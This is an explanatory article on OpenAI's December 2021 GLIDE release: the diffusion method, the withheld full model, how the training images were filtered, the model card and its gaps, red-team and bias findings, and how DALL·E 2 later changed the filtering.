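# OpenAI's GLIDE Model Card and Filtered Small-Model Release (December 2021)

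## What OpenAI released in December 2021 and what it withheld

GLIDE (Guided Language to Image Diffusion for Generation and Editing) is a system that makes pictures from written descriptions and edits existing pictures according to written instructions. OpenAI, the American company behind the GPT language models, described it in December 2021. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) explain how they built the full system, whose main model has 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns, also called weights). OpenAI kept those weights private. Instead, it published the weights of GLIDE (filtered), a model with 300 million parameters trained on images that had been filtered to remove people, violent objects and some hate symbols.

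The choice mattered because a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machine, change it and train it further. The AI news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI was holding back the large model "for now", but Nichol and colleagues name no date or condition for a later release.

### How GLIDE turns text into a picture

GLIDE is a diffusion model, so it makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. To train such a model, researchers gradually add noise to a real image until only noise is left. At each step, they multiply the pixel values by √α and add random noise with variance 1 − α, where α is slightly below 1. The network receives a noisy image and the step number, and predicts the noise in the image. Its error is the squared difference between the noise it predicted and the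 noise the researchers added.

A network that does this well can run the process in reverse. It starts with pure static, predicts the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. Nichol and colleagues used 150 steps for most of the pictures in their paper and 250 for their evaluations. A second network, a transformer (the architecture behind language models), turns the caption into vectors that the image network uses at each of its attention layers.

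Giving the network the caption turns out not to be enough. Pictures made this way tend to look less real and match the text less closely than they could, so the researchers added a technique called guidance. An early form of it required a separate classifier, a network that had learned to recognise what noisy images contain, to push each step towards the wanted label. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to manage without the classifier. At every step the diffusion model makes two predictions of the noise, one with the caption (the conditional prediction) and one with an empty caption (the unconditional). The sampler then combines them:

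prediction = unconditional + *s* × (conditional − unconditional)

The number *s* is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one value in one pixel the model predicts 0.2 without the caption and 0.5 with it. The difference, 0.3, is the caption's contribution. At *s* = 1 the formula returns the conditional prediction, 0.5. At *s* = 3 it triples the caption's contribution and gives 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, well above both predictions. The drawback is that a high scale makes the pictures for a given caption more alike.

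Nichol and colleagues enabled one network to make both predictions by briefly training it further with 20% of the captions replaced by empty text. *Generative Models* (2026), a technical text on the field, suggests that this works better than a classifier because a classifier can get the label right from a small part of an image, while the diffusion model's prediction has to account for the whole image.

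The researchers also tried another form of guidance based on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image fits a caption. Radford and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. One half of the model turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for a caption. The score is the dot product of the two lists, which training raises when the image and caption belong together and lowers when they don't. CLIP guidance calculates which small change to a diffusion model's half-finished picture would raise the score, and shifts the next step in that direction. Because ordinary CLIP learned from clean images and a half-finished picture is full of noise, Nichol and colleagues trained a version on noisy images, which they call noised CLIP.

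Human judges preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance. Its Elo score for photorealism was 82.7, against −73.2 for CLIP guidance, a gap that corresponds to winning about 71% of pairings. It also scored higher for matching the caption, 110.9 to 29.3. CLIP guidance had done better on the automatic measure of caption match, but that measure was itself a CLIP score, and the researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was producing images that raised this score without matching the caption any better. The project still used CLIP for other purposes, including helping to filter the training data.

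### The full model and how it compared with DALL·E

GLIDE generates images in two stages. The base model, a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, produces a 64 × 64 pixel image from a caption. Roughly 2.3 billion of its parameters process the image and 1.2 billion process the text. A second diffusion model with 1.5 billion parameters, the upsampler, then uses the caption to enlarge the image to 256 × 256. Generating one image took 15 seconds on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

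The system can also edit images through inpainting, in which a user erases part of an image and types what should go there, and the model fills the gap. Nichol and colleagues trained the model for this task by erasing random regions of training images and giving it what remained and a map of the missing area. The filled-in part tends to match the lighting and style of its surroundings, with plausible shadows and reflections. Users can also make several edits in a row. In one demonstration, the researchers generated a cozy living room, then added a painting of a corgi, a coffee table and a vase of flowers, one prompt at a time.

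OpenAI compared GLIDE with DALL·E, the text-to-image system it had announced in January 2021. DALL·E had 12 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GLIDE's base model, but the two were trained on the same dataset with about the same computation. Judges saw a picture from each system and chose the more photorealistic one or, in a separate test, the one that better matched the caption. GLIDE won 87% of the comparisons for photorealism and 69% for caption match.

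DALL·E had an advantage in that comparison because the researchers used CLIP reranking for its images but not for GLIDE's. In CLIP reranking, the system generates many candidates for a caption, scores them with CLIP, and keeps only the best. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the DALL·E paper, used 512 candidates as standard. The researchers also ran DALL·E at two settings of randomness, and the 87% and 69% figures come from the setting that suited DALL·E better.

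In these figures, a tie counted as half a win for each side, so 80% outright wins and 14% ties would also yield 87%. Some of GLIDE's advantage in realism came from sharper pictures. DALL·E's were blurry because it stored images in compressed form, so the researchers passed GLIDE's pictures through the same compression and asked the judges again. GLIDE still won, but its share fell to 66% for photorealism and 61% for caption match.

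### Why OpenAI kept the full model private

OpenAI gives its reasons in sections 1 and 6 of the paper. In section 1, Nichol and colleagues write that the model can greatly reduce the effort needed to produce convincing disinformation or deepfakes (fabricated images that pass for real ones, typically of real people). In section 6, on safety, they add that it lets unskilled users quickly make convincing edits to existing images, and conclude that releasing it "without safeguards" would lower the skill needed to make such fakes. They are also concerned about bias, because the model's images reflect prejudices in the training data and people who use the model could spread those prejudices unintentionally.

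Nichol and colleagues open by noting that illustrations and photographs can take specialised skills and hours of work, which a text-driven tool would save. The argument is that it would save a forger the same hours. The paper's editing demonstrations make this worry fairly concrete, since their prompts include "a man with red hair" and "a man wearing a white hat".

The paper does not measure the danger of releasing the model. Judges in the DALL·E comparison chose which of two generated pictures looked more real, but nobody tested whether people would mistake GLIDE's output for a photograph or how much time it would save someone making a fake. The case for withholding the model was a reasonable forecast based on what the system could visibly do.

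OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, but Nichol and colleagues published its architecture, training settings and guidance method. They also tested the effect of model size by training GLIDE (small), an unreleased 300-million-parameter model, on the full model's unfiltered dataset. With guidance, the small model had an Elo score of 28.2 for photorealism. The 3.5-billion-parameter model scored 133.0 with guidance but only −23.9 without it. The small model with guidance therefore beat the large one without it, though it would lose to the large one with guidance in about 65% of pairings. Size helped, but a competent team with enough data and computing power could have used the paper to reproduce most of the model's other advantages. Withholding the weights kept the full model from people who could not do that, which fits the stated worry about unskilled users.

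### What the repository contains

OpenAI's *GLIDE* (2021) repository on the code-sharing site GitHub dates from 10 December 2021. The code in it downloads six files of weights, which amount to a complete working system on a small scale:

- the 300-million-parameter base model, GLIDE (filtered), which makes 64 × 64 pictures
- a small upsampler that enlarges them to 256 × 256
- a version of the base model for inpainting
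- a version of the upsampler for inpainting
- the image half of a noised CLIP model, which OpenAI also trained on filtered data
- the text half of that noised CLIP model

Three notebooks, documents that combine code with its results and run in a web browser, show how to use the files. The first makes pictures from text using classifier-free guidance at a scale of 3, and the formula given earlier is a single line of its code. The second also makes pictures from text but uses noised CLIP as the guide. The third, for inpainting, adds a corgi to a photograph of grass, and users can substitute another image by changing the file name in the code. OpenAI notes in the code that one picture takes under a minute on a graphics processor and perhaps 20 minutes on an ordinary processor, so a hobbyist could run the model.

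Surprisingly, the release included an inpainting tool, even though quick, convincing edits to existing images were half of OpenAI's stated worry. The released version was weaker, and its training data had been filtered to remove images of people.

OpenAI released the software under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software free of charge, provided that copies keep the copyright notice, and it disclaims all warranty and liability. It lists no forbidden uses. OpenAI put its advice on use in a separate model card, which the licence does not mention or require anyone to follow.

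The repository does not include the training data, filtered or unfiltered, or any script for training a model from scratch. It also omits GLIDE (small), which outsiders could have used to check what the filtering had changed.

### Model cards and the earlier DALL·E release

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and explains what it is for, how well it works and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. They had in mind failures like those of the commercial recognition systems that did not detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. People discovered such faults only after the products were in use, because the products came with little or no documentation of how well they performed.

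Mitchell and colleagues proposed a record of one or two pages with nine suggested sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats with recommendations. Above all, they wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations such as age and sex together, since a good average can hide poor results for a particular group. They left developers free to adapt the sections and did not ask them to reveal proprietary training methods.

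OpenAI had already released only part of a system with DALL·E. In its *DALL·E* (2021) announcement on 5 January, OpenAI showed the system's images and said of the risks only that it planned to analyse issues such as bias and the effect on certain professions. DALL·E consists of a discrete VAE, which compresses a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid of codes, and a large transformer, which generates the codes for a matching image from a caption. OpenAI's *DALL-E* (2021) repository, dated 23 February 2021, contains only the discrete VAE, and OpenAI states there that the transformer is not part of the release.

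OpenAI's *Model Card* (2021) for the compressor cites Mitchell and colleagues, gives the intended use as helping others train their own generative models, warns against using it where fine detail matters, and says that OpenAI will not release the dataset. That package did not let users generate images from text, but GLIDE (filtered), released ten months later, let anyone do so. The model's small size and the selection of its training images limited what it could produce.

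## How the training images were filtered

To train GLIDE (filtered), OpenAI gathered several hundred million new images from the internet instead of filtering the full model's dataset, which was the same one used for DALL·E. Nichol and colleagues write in the GLIDE paper that the new images hardly overlap with the datasets used for CLIP and DALL·E. OpenAI then removed images of people, violent objects and hate symbols, using a separate filter for each. Appendix F.1 of the paper explains how they built the filters.

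In the model card, Nichol and colleagues put the filtered dataset at about 67 million image-caption pairs and the training set for the released noised CLIP model at about 137 million. The larger set combines those 67 million pairs with a filtered version of the original CLIP data.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the filters removed. Subtracting 67 million from 137 million leaves about 70 million pairs from the CLIP data, which originally held 400 million. If OpenAI ran the same filters over all 400 million, which neither document confirms, it discarded about five pairs in six. At that rate, the new dataset would have held around 380 million pairs before filtering, which fits "several hundred million".

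### The people filter

The researchers labelled several thousand random images from the dataset, yes or no, for "humans and human-like objects". To extend those labels to hundreds of millions of other images, they trained a small classifier on the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for images, because a few thousand examples are too few to train a good image recogniser from scratch.

The CLIP model the researchers used takes a square image, 224 pixels on a side, and most photographs are not square. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 224 pixels, then cut out three squares, one at each end of the longer side and one in the middle. CLIP produced a list of numbers for each square, and the researchers averaged the three lists. A central square alone could have missed a person at the edge of the picture. The three squares still leave gaps when the longer side is more than three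 times the shorter one. Averaging also weakens the signal from a person who appears in only one square.

The classifier was a support vector machine. If each image's list of numbers is a point in space, this method looks for the boundary that separates the "person" points from the "no person" points with the widest possible margin. The examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, fix its position. Nichol and colleagues used a version with an RBF kernel, a formula for similarity that allows the boundary to curve. In its standard form, the score for a new image *x* is:

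score(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²) + *b*

Each *x*ᵢ is a support vector. Its weight *w*ᵢ is positive if that example showed a person and negative otherwise. γ controls how fast the vector's influence fades with distance. The filter discards any image that scores above zero.

The last term, the bias *b*, sets how readily the filter discards images. Suppose a dim photograph of a man scores −0.2 and a photograph of a coat on a stand scores −0.1. The filter keeps both. If the researchers raise *b* by 0.3, the scores become 0.1 and 0.2, and the filter correctly discards the photograph of the man but also discards the one of the coat by mistake.

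Nichol and colleagues adjusted the bias until the false negative rate, the share of images with people that the filter let through, was below 1%. They then ran the filter on a separate batch of 1,024 images, looked through the ones it had passed, and found no people.

An earlier version of the filter missed some people who were in low light or partly hidden. The researchers replaced its CLIP model, ViT-B/32, with ViT-B/16. The final number in each name is the width in pixels of the patches the model divides an image into. ViT-B/32 divides a 224-pixel square into 49 patches and ViT-B/16 divides it into 196, so a half-hidden figure that fills part of one large patch may cover several smaller ones. The change fixed every failure the researchers had already seen, which is encouraging, but a new set of dim and cluttered photographs would have been a harder test.

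Nichol and colleagues wanted to find all people in all types of surroundings, so they did not use an off-the-shelf face detector, though it would have been less work. They write that modern face detection often struggles with this, especially across demographic groups, and cite *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). That paper tested three commercial systems and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The systems classified gender from a face, so the result is only indirect evidence about finding faces. A more basic problem is that a face detector can't be expected to find someone photographed from behind.

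Appendix F.1 doesn't break down the CLIP-based filter's errors by skin tone, age or sex, so readers can't tell whether the filter avoided the uneven performance that discouraged the researchers from using face detectors.

### Violent objects and hate symbols

Random sampling finds enough images of people to train a filter because people are common in web images, but weapons are much rarer. If one image in 500 showed a weapon, labeling 5,000 random images would turn up about ten examples, too few to train on. So for the second filter, the researchers used CLIP to search the dataset for images matching words and phrases such as "weapon" and "violence". They then trained a support vector machine on the few hundred positive and negative examples they found.

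The researchers then improved the classifier by active learning, using the current version to choose which images to label next. They picked images close to its boundary, where it was least certain, labelled a few hundred more, retrained it and repeated this several times. Finally, they tuned the bias to miss under 1%, as before, and again found no misses in a separate batch of 1,024. The method needs few labelled images, but it depends on the first search. If CLIP did not associate some kind of weapon with the search terms, the classifier might place such images far on the harmless side of its boundary, where nobody would look at them.

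The researchers began the same way with hate symbols, using CLIP to search for them, but found very few. They took this as a sign that their data sources had already removed such content. CLIP may also have been bad at finding it, and the researchers report no check that would distinguish between the two explanations.

The dataset contained almost no examples of hate symbols to learn from, so the researchers used a search engine to collect images of two symbols prevalent in America, the swastika and the Confederate flag. Active learning supplied more harmless images near the classifier's decision boundary but no further examples of the symbols. The researchers tuned this filter to miss less than 1% as well, but they measured that rate on the images they had collected. Search engines tend to return clear, central pictures of their subject, so the rate may not hold for a small flag in the background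 of a street scene. The paper reports no test on a separate batch for this filter, and other hate symbols remained a risk.

Neither the paper nor the card describes a separate filter for sexual images. The people filter probably removed most of them, since nearly all such images show people or human-like figures. *PASS*, a dataset without people that Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) built at Oxford, provides some evidence for this. After running face and person detectors over their images, they used another classifier to rank the remaining images by how likely they were to be pornographic. They looked at the 500 highest-ranked images in each of two categories, photographs and drawings, and found nothing pornographic. Their detectors were different from OpenAI's filter, so this evidence is only indirect.

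### What the clean test of 1,024 images shows

Finding no people in a sample doesn't mean that there were none in the dataset, but it does limit how many there could have been. Suppose a share *p* of the images that passed the filter contain a person. The chance that *n* of them, picked at random, contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

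*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Medical researchers use the same shortcut when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero cases that the effect never occurs.

The researchers inspected only those of the 1,024 images that had passed the filter, and the paper does not give their number. If all of them had passed, the upper bound would be 3/1,024, or 0.29%, which is about 196,000 images of people in a dataset of 67 million. If a quarter had passed, the bound would be 3/256, or 1.2%, which is about 785,000 images. A quarter is a plausible guess, given how much of the data the filters seem to have removed.

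These are upper limits, and the true number could be far lower. The bound is a share of the images that passed the filter, while the false negative rate is a share of all the original images with people. If 200 million of the original images showed people, a 1% false negative rate would have let in 2 million of them, about 3% of the filtered dataset. The clean test did add information, because a ceiling of 785,000 means the filter would have missed less than 0.4% of those 200 million.

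Larger checks of other datasets suggest how much a small one can miss. *RedCaps* (2021), a collection of captioned images from Reddit, used a face detector to remove images of people. A manual check of 50,000 of the remaining images found 79 with identifiable faces, about 0.16%. At that rate, a check of 256 images would find no faces two times in three. *Multimodal C4* (2023), a much larger web dataset, had a higher rate. Of the 912 images checked, 23, or 2.5%, arguably still showed a face, though about half of those faces were tiny or blurred. At that rate, a check of 256 images would find no faces only about once in 700 tries. OpenAI's result therefore makes a rate as high as 2.5% very unlikely, but it can't rule out that the filter let in 100,000 people.

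The identical result for violent objects is much weaker evidence. If one image in 500 showed a weapon, a random batch of 1,024 would contain about two, and even a filter that removed nothing would have a 13% chance of passing. A better test would have used a batch with many images known to show weapons.

Even removing every unwanted image might not have stopped the model from generating such images. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers trained an image model on 1.5 million real web images after removing everything that a safety classifier flagged, and 23.1% of its test outputs were still unsafe. A model can apparently combine harmless parts into some unwanted pictures, so counting the images a filter missed can't replace testing the model itself.

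### What a cautious filter throws away

A filter that rarely misses a person will also discard many images without one, such as a photo of a coat on a stand. Nichol and colleagues report how often their filters missed images they were meant to remove, but not how often they removed harmless ones, so how many were lost can only be roughly estimated.

One way to make such an estimate is to use the share of web images that show people. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) reports that a person detector found people in 4.16 million of the 12 million captioned images in a public dataset, about 35%. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) gives a higher figure for another web dataset, with faces in about 57,000 of 100,000 random images.

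If the higher figure held for CLIP's 400 million images, 172 million of them would have had no face, yet only about 70 million images seem to have survived the filters. OpenAI would then have discarded some 100 million images without a face, or three in every five. Some of those would have shown people from behind, or statues and dolls, which the filter was meant to catch. OpenAI may also have trimmed the data in ways it doesn't describe. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the filters removed many harmless pictures.

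Even correct removals discard useful data. *Pristine Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on safe data loses the useful visual information in the unsafe images. For example, filtering out a photograph of a cook also removes the pans, stove and steam in it.

It is less clear how much this harms a model. Asano and colleagues found that leaving images of people out of the first stage of training made almost no difference to image-recognition models, even on tasks such as working out a person's pose. But the later training for those tasks did include people, and recognising a picture is easier than generating one. In *No Safe Dose*, filtering had a negligible effect on the quality of generated images, but the comparison was with a dataset in which only 1.2% of the images were unsafe, whereas OpenAI seems to have removed most of its data.

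OpenAI made this trade-off deliberately. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, its post about a later system for which it reused the method, explains that OpenAI prioritized removing all the bad data over keeping all the good data because developers can always teach a model new things with more training, but making it forget something is much harder. This argument is stronger for published weights because OpenAI could not recall them, although anyone who downloads them can also teach the model new things.

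OpenAI later loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. This left more data for training. The broad filters had also been removing a disproportionate number of images of women.

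## What the model card says and what OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI described the behaviour of GLIDE (filtered) in a model card and in the GLIDE paper. The model card, a file of about 500 words in the repository, has five parts: overview, datasets, performance, intended use and limitations. The paper covers the model in section 6 and the appendices, and almost all the safety testing appears only there.

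### The card's advice to users

The one-sentence overview names the two models the card covers, GLIDE (filtered) and the noised CLIP model, and links to the paper. The datasets section gives the sizes of the two training sets and the subjects OpenAI tried to filter out.

Nichol and colleagues write in the card that the model's pictures often look "semi-realistic". They blame its small size for its trouble with compositional tasks and with attaching attributes to the right objects. For example, such a model may swap the colours when asked for a red cube on a blue one. They add that removing people from the data limited the model's knowledge of the world, especially of anything that involves people. They also blame the dataset for making the model worse at composing several objects in complex ways than models of similar size trained on OpenAI's internal data.

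The card contains no measurements. OpenAI explains there that most of its evaluations use prompts that often call for people, which puts GLIDE (filtered) at an unfair disadvantage, and that evaluating people-free models is still an open area of research. The first point is reasonable, but OpenAI could have reduced the disadvantage simply by leaving out the examples with people in them. Google researchers did this five months later for their Imagen model. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) reports that judges preferred Imagen's pictures to the real photographs in MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned images, 39.2% of the time on the full collection and 43.6% of the time on a version without people.

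In the model card, OpenAI gives the intended use as research on generative models and does "not currently recommend" commercial use because of the model's limitations and biases. The card lists two tasks, generating images from text and editing them step by step through inpainting, and states that the models are not intended to generate people or the other filtered subjects. The MIT licence still allows all of these uses, and *LAION-5B* (2022) describes a later project to retrain the model to draw people.

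### Biases that survived the filtering

The limitations part of the card begins with biases that extend beyond images of people. For example, OpenAI asked for "toys for boys" and "toys for girls" using the same random seed, so both pictures started from identical noise. The card mentions only that the outputs differed, but in the paper, Nichol and colleagues specify that the prompt for girls produced more pink toys and stuffed animals. Removing photographs of children doesn't remove this association, because the model can learn it from captioned pictures of toys.

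When asked for "a religious place", the model tended to draw churches, and classifier-free guidance made the tendency stronger. The mathematics of guidance suggests why. In an idealised model, the chance of getting image *x* for caption *c* is proportional to:

*p*(*x*) × *p*(*c* | *x*)^*s*

Here *p*(*x*) is how common the image is, *p*(*c* | *x*) is how likely that image is to have that caption, and *s* is the guidance scale. Suppose churches and temples are equally common in the training data, but people caption churches as "a religious place" twice as often. At *s* = 1, which means no guidance, the model generates churches two times in three. At *s* = 3, the factor of two becomes 2³ = 8, and it generates them eight times in nine. Real sampling follows this formula only roughly, but the example shows how guidance can turn a modest skew in the data into a strong one at the scale used in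 OpenAI's example notebook. The paper shows sample images with and without guidance but doesn't report how often churches appear in each.

The card also warns of a bias towards "Western-centric concepts" in the training data. The paper is more critical, reporting a strong Western bias for some prompts, often stronger than that of a diffusion model already available to the public. Nichol and colleagues attribute this partly to their own filtering choices, since both of the hate symbols they targeted are prevalent in America.

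The card therefore warns that the model may be more prone to generating other hate symbols, and adds that it is worse at symbols in general. The paper illustrates this general weakness by comparing GLIDE (filtered) and GLIDE (small) pictures of the Star of David, a religious symbol that OpenAI had not targeted. The researchers suspect that the smaller dataset caused the weakness. If so, the weakness gave some accidental protection against hate symbols that the filter didn't cover, and a larger training set could have removed that protection.

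In *DIG In* (2023), Hall, Ross and colleagues at Meta tested the released model and four other image generators for geographic bias. They generated pictures of everyday objects such as bags, cars and stoves, sometimes adding a region or country to the prompt, and compared them with real photographs from around the world. They measured realism as the share of generated pictures that resembled the real ones. They measured diversity as the share of real photographs that had a similar generated picture, so a model that generates the same realistic stove every time would score poorly on diversity.

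GLIDE roughly followed that pattern, with strong realism, poor diversity and a poor match to the prompt. When the prompt named a region, the five models tended to do worse for Africa, East Asia and West Asia than for Europe and the Americas. Naming a country instead of a region improved diversity for most regions in the other four models. For GLIDE, it helped only with Africa and East Asia, and made realism and diversity worse elsewhere. This fits the card's warning, although the network Hall and colleagues used to compare images may be better at recognising Western scenes.

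### Tests that appear only in the paper

OpenAI also red-teamed GLIDE (filtered), deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output. Nichol and colleagues gave the model a set of adversarial prompts and found that none produced a recognisable human. They concluded that the people filter had missed few enough images of people.

The result is reassuring, but the paper doesn't give the number of prompts or pictures, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the filter, since a model this small might draw people badly even after training on many pictures of them. Testing GLIDE (small) on the same prompts would have helped settle this. The paper also reports no result for violent objects when GLIDE (filtered) is used alone.

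The researchers then put GLIDE (filtered) into a public program that used CLIP to guide a diffusion model, to see what would happen if users combined GLIDE with other models. The public CLIP model was trained on unfiltered images, so it could steer the picture towards things missing from GLIDE's training data. The combination produced some recognisable facial expressions and some hateful imagery.

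OpenAI defended the release by saying that people could already make such face-like pictures without GLIDE. The same CLIP model produced images of roughly the same quality when it guided a public diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In Appendix F.2, Nichol and colleagues add that CLIP and the ImageNet model often gave more recognisable results. This is a good argument that the release added little risk at the time, but it doesn't make the filter an effective barrier, and they acknowledge that the face-like pictures show one of its limitations.

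OpenAI also tested the noised CLIP model it planned to release, using it to guide both GLIDE (filtered) and a public ImageNet model. On the prompts OpenAI tried, the noised CLIP model did not significantly improve images of people or violence compared with existing public CLIP models.

Nichol and colleagues write in the paper that GLIDE (filtered) can still edit images through inpainting and that the potential for misuse needs further research. Filtering the training data is less effective for inpainting because the user supplies the photograph, which can already show a real person. A misleading edit may only require changing an object or the background. The paper reports no red-team results for inpainting, and the model card lists it as an intended use without mentioning misuse.

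Finally, the researchers tested whether the model copied its training images. They generated images for 30,000 prompts from the training set and used CLIP to measure how similar each one was to the original image for its prompt. They inspected the most similar pairs and found no faithful reproductions.

The 30,000 prompts were about one in 2,200 of the dataset's 67 million. If CLIP reliably placed any copies among the closest pairs, the inspection effectively covered all 30,000, and the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 0.01% on the share of prompts that produce copies. If the researchers chose the prompts at random, up to about 6,700 prompts across the dataset could still produce copies. The researchers compared each picture only with the training image for the same prompt, so they could have missed copies of other training images.

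### Separating the effects of size and data

The paper has better evidence about the effect of model size than about the effect of filtering. Human judges compared the 3.5-billion-parameter model with GLIDE (small), which had trained on the same data. The 65% win rate given earlier for the larger model's photorealism, with guidance, comes from a formula that turns an Elo gap of *d* points into the stronger model's expected share of wins:

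share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With guidance, the large model scored 140.5 for matching the caption and the small model scored 70.9. Under the Elo system, that 69.6-point gap means the large model would be expected to win about 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Each model used its best guidance scale, which was 3 for the large model and 4 for the small one. The large model was clearly better, but its advantage was modest given that it had more than ten times as many parameters.

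That evaluation did not include GLIDE (filtered). The paper's only evidence of its performance is a set of sample images from all three models. Both small models often failed to attach attributes to the right objects, which suggests that size was the cause. The two models trained on the full dataset were much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator, which suggests that the data mattered too.

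However, although OpenAI used the same training settings for GLIDE (small) and GLIDE (filtered), their images came from largely different collections, and the filtered dataset was smaller. The hedgehog pictures may have been worse because the filters removed useful images, because there were fewer images overall, or because the new collection was less varied to begin with. A fairer comparison would have used a model trained on 67 million images picked at random from the new collection before filtering. Without that comparison, the card's explanation that removing people limited the model's knowledge is plausible but untested.

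### An independent test of composition

A year after the release, Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022) measured one of the weaknesses that the card describes. Their paper, *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested whether models could follow prompts such as "a donut above an airplane". The researchers paired 80 common objects in every possible way and wrote eight prompts for each pair, covering left, right, above and below in both orders. This made 25,280 prompts, and each model generated four pictures per prompt. The researchers then used an object detector to find the two objects and compared the positions of their centres.

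Gokhale and colleagues' code page links to OpenAI's GLIDE repository, so they tested the released model. It drew both objects in 3.36% of pictures and placed them correctly in 1.98%. DALL·E 2, which OpenAI announced four months after GLIDE, drew both objects in 63.93% and placed them correctly in 37.89%.

When both objects appeared, each model placed them correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about half the time for random placement. GLIDE's main problem was therefore getting both objects into the picture, which fits the card's warning about composing multiple objects.

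The absence of people from the training data explains little of this. The word "person" appears in 632 of the prompts, or 2.5%. Even if GLIDE failed on all of them, leaving them out would raise its rate of drawing both objects only from 3.36% to about 3.45%. Part of the problem seems to have been how the model used the prompt. When Gokhale and colleagues ran GLIDE with Composable Diffusion, which makes separate predictions for parts of a prompt and combines them, the rate rose to 10.17%.

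These scores are now of historical interest. *Why Settle for Mid* (2025) reports that an improved version of the image model Stable Diffusion XL scores about 73% to 82% on the same measure, depending on the direction. Researchers have since made the tests harder. In *SpatialReward* (2026), the model Qwen-Image scores 0.87 out of 1 on a simpler benchmark but 0.23 on a new one that includes depth, which way objects face and the position of written text.

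### What the card leaves out

The card covers only some of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues suggested for model cards:

| Suggested section | What OpenAI's card contains |
|---|---|
| Model details | The models' names and a link to the paper, but no date, parameter count, licence or contact |
| Intended use | Research, with two intended tasks and a list of unintended subjects |
| Factors | No breakdown by groups or conditions |
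| Metrics | None |
| Evaluation data | None |
| Training data | Approximate sizes and filtered subjects, but no named sources |
| Quantitative analyses | None, with an explanation |
| Ethical considerations | Examples of bias, but no discussion of misuse |
| Caveats and recommendations | Warnings about complex prompts, unfamiliar concepts and commercial use |

Some of these gaps are understandable. Mitchell and colleagues designed the format mainly for models that analyse people, and results by age or skin tone would make little sense for a model that isn't meant to draw people. But they also allowed for factors such as culture and geography. Even a count of churches in 100 pictures of "a religious place" would have given users a figure to compare with other models.

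Leaving out the red teaming is harder to justify. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to use the ethical considerations section to describe what they did to reduce risks, who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how serious it could be. Developers who don't know should write that they considered the question and could not answer it. OpenAI had relevant findings on people, combined models and inpainting, but reported them only in the paper. The card links to the paper, so OpenAI was not hiding them.

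The card also doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the full model. It doesn't mention disinformation, deepfakes or the 3.5-billion-parameter model, and it gives no reason for removing images of people. A developer considering training GLIDE (filtered) on photographs of people would learn from the card that OpenAI did not intend this use, but would have to read the paper to find out why.

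## What happened to the released model and what DALL·E 2 changed

By the end of 2022, volunteers at LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, had trained GLIDE (filtered) further on web data and shown that it could draw people, including a group walking in the rain with umbrellas. The MIT licence allowed this, and OpenAI had no technical way to prevent it. The filters limited what the model could do at release, but anyone could train it further on the kinds of photographs OpenAI had left out.

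Researchers also used the weights as the card intended. Hall and colleagues tested five models for geographic bias in May and June 2023, almost a year and a half after GLIDE's release. GLIDE was one of three openly available models, and the other two ran behind paid interfaces. Other researchers can repeat such a test exactly on a downloaded copy because it doesn't change, while the owner of a paid service can change its model at any time.

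### DALL·E 2 and its filters

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and did not publish its weights. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page credits the research to five people, including Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal, who are listed first on the GLIDE paper. Judges preferred DALL·E 2's images to those of the first DALL·E 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% of the time for caption match. GLIDE had scored 87% and 69% in its own comparison with the first DALL·E. The GLIDE model that OpenAI withheld may therefore have been nearly as good as DALL·E 2, although the two tests could have used different prompts and settings.

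Unlike the released GLIDE model, DALL·E 2 was trained on images of people. Its training data consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI filtered out graphic violence and sexual content, which removed about 5% of the data, while GLIDE's filters seem to have removed around five images in six. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges in its post on the filtering that most of the images it removed for DALL·E 2 did not break its content policy.

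For DALL·E 2, OpenAI again trained classifiers through active learning, as it had for GLIDE, but changed how it chose images for people to label. To reduce false alarms, it set the classifier's threshold low enough to flag many harmless images, then asked people to label them. The labels helped correct the classifier's mistakes in confusing harmless images with violent or sexual ones, and labellers saw less disturbing material.

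Finding the images the classifier missed was harder. OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and noted which known violent or sexual images they tended to miss. It then searched the unlabelled data for similar images and had people label those too. This search could find images of a kind of weapon that GLIDE's filter might have missed, but only if the labelled data already included at least one similar image.

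### Two GLIDE models and a missing group of women

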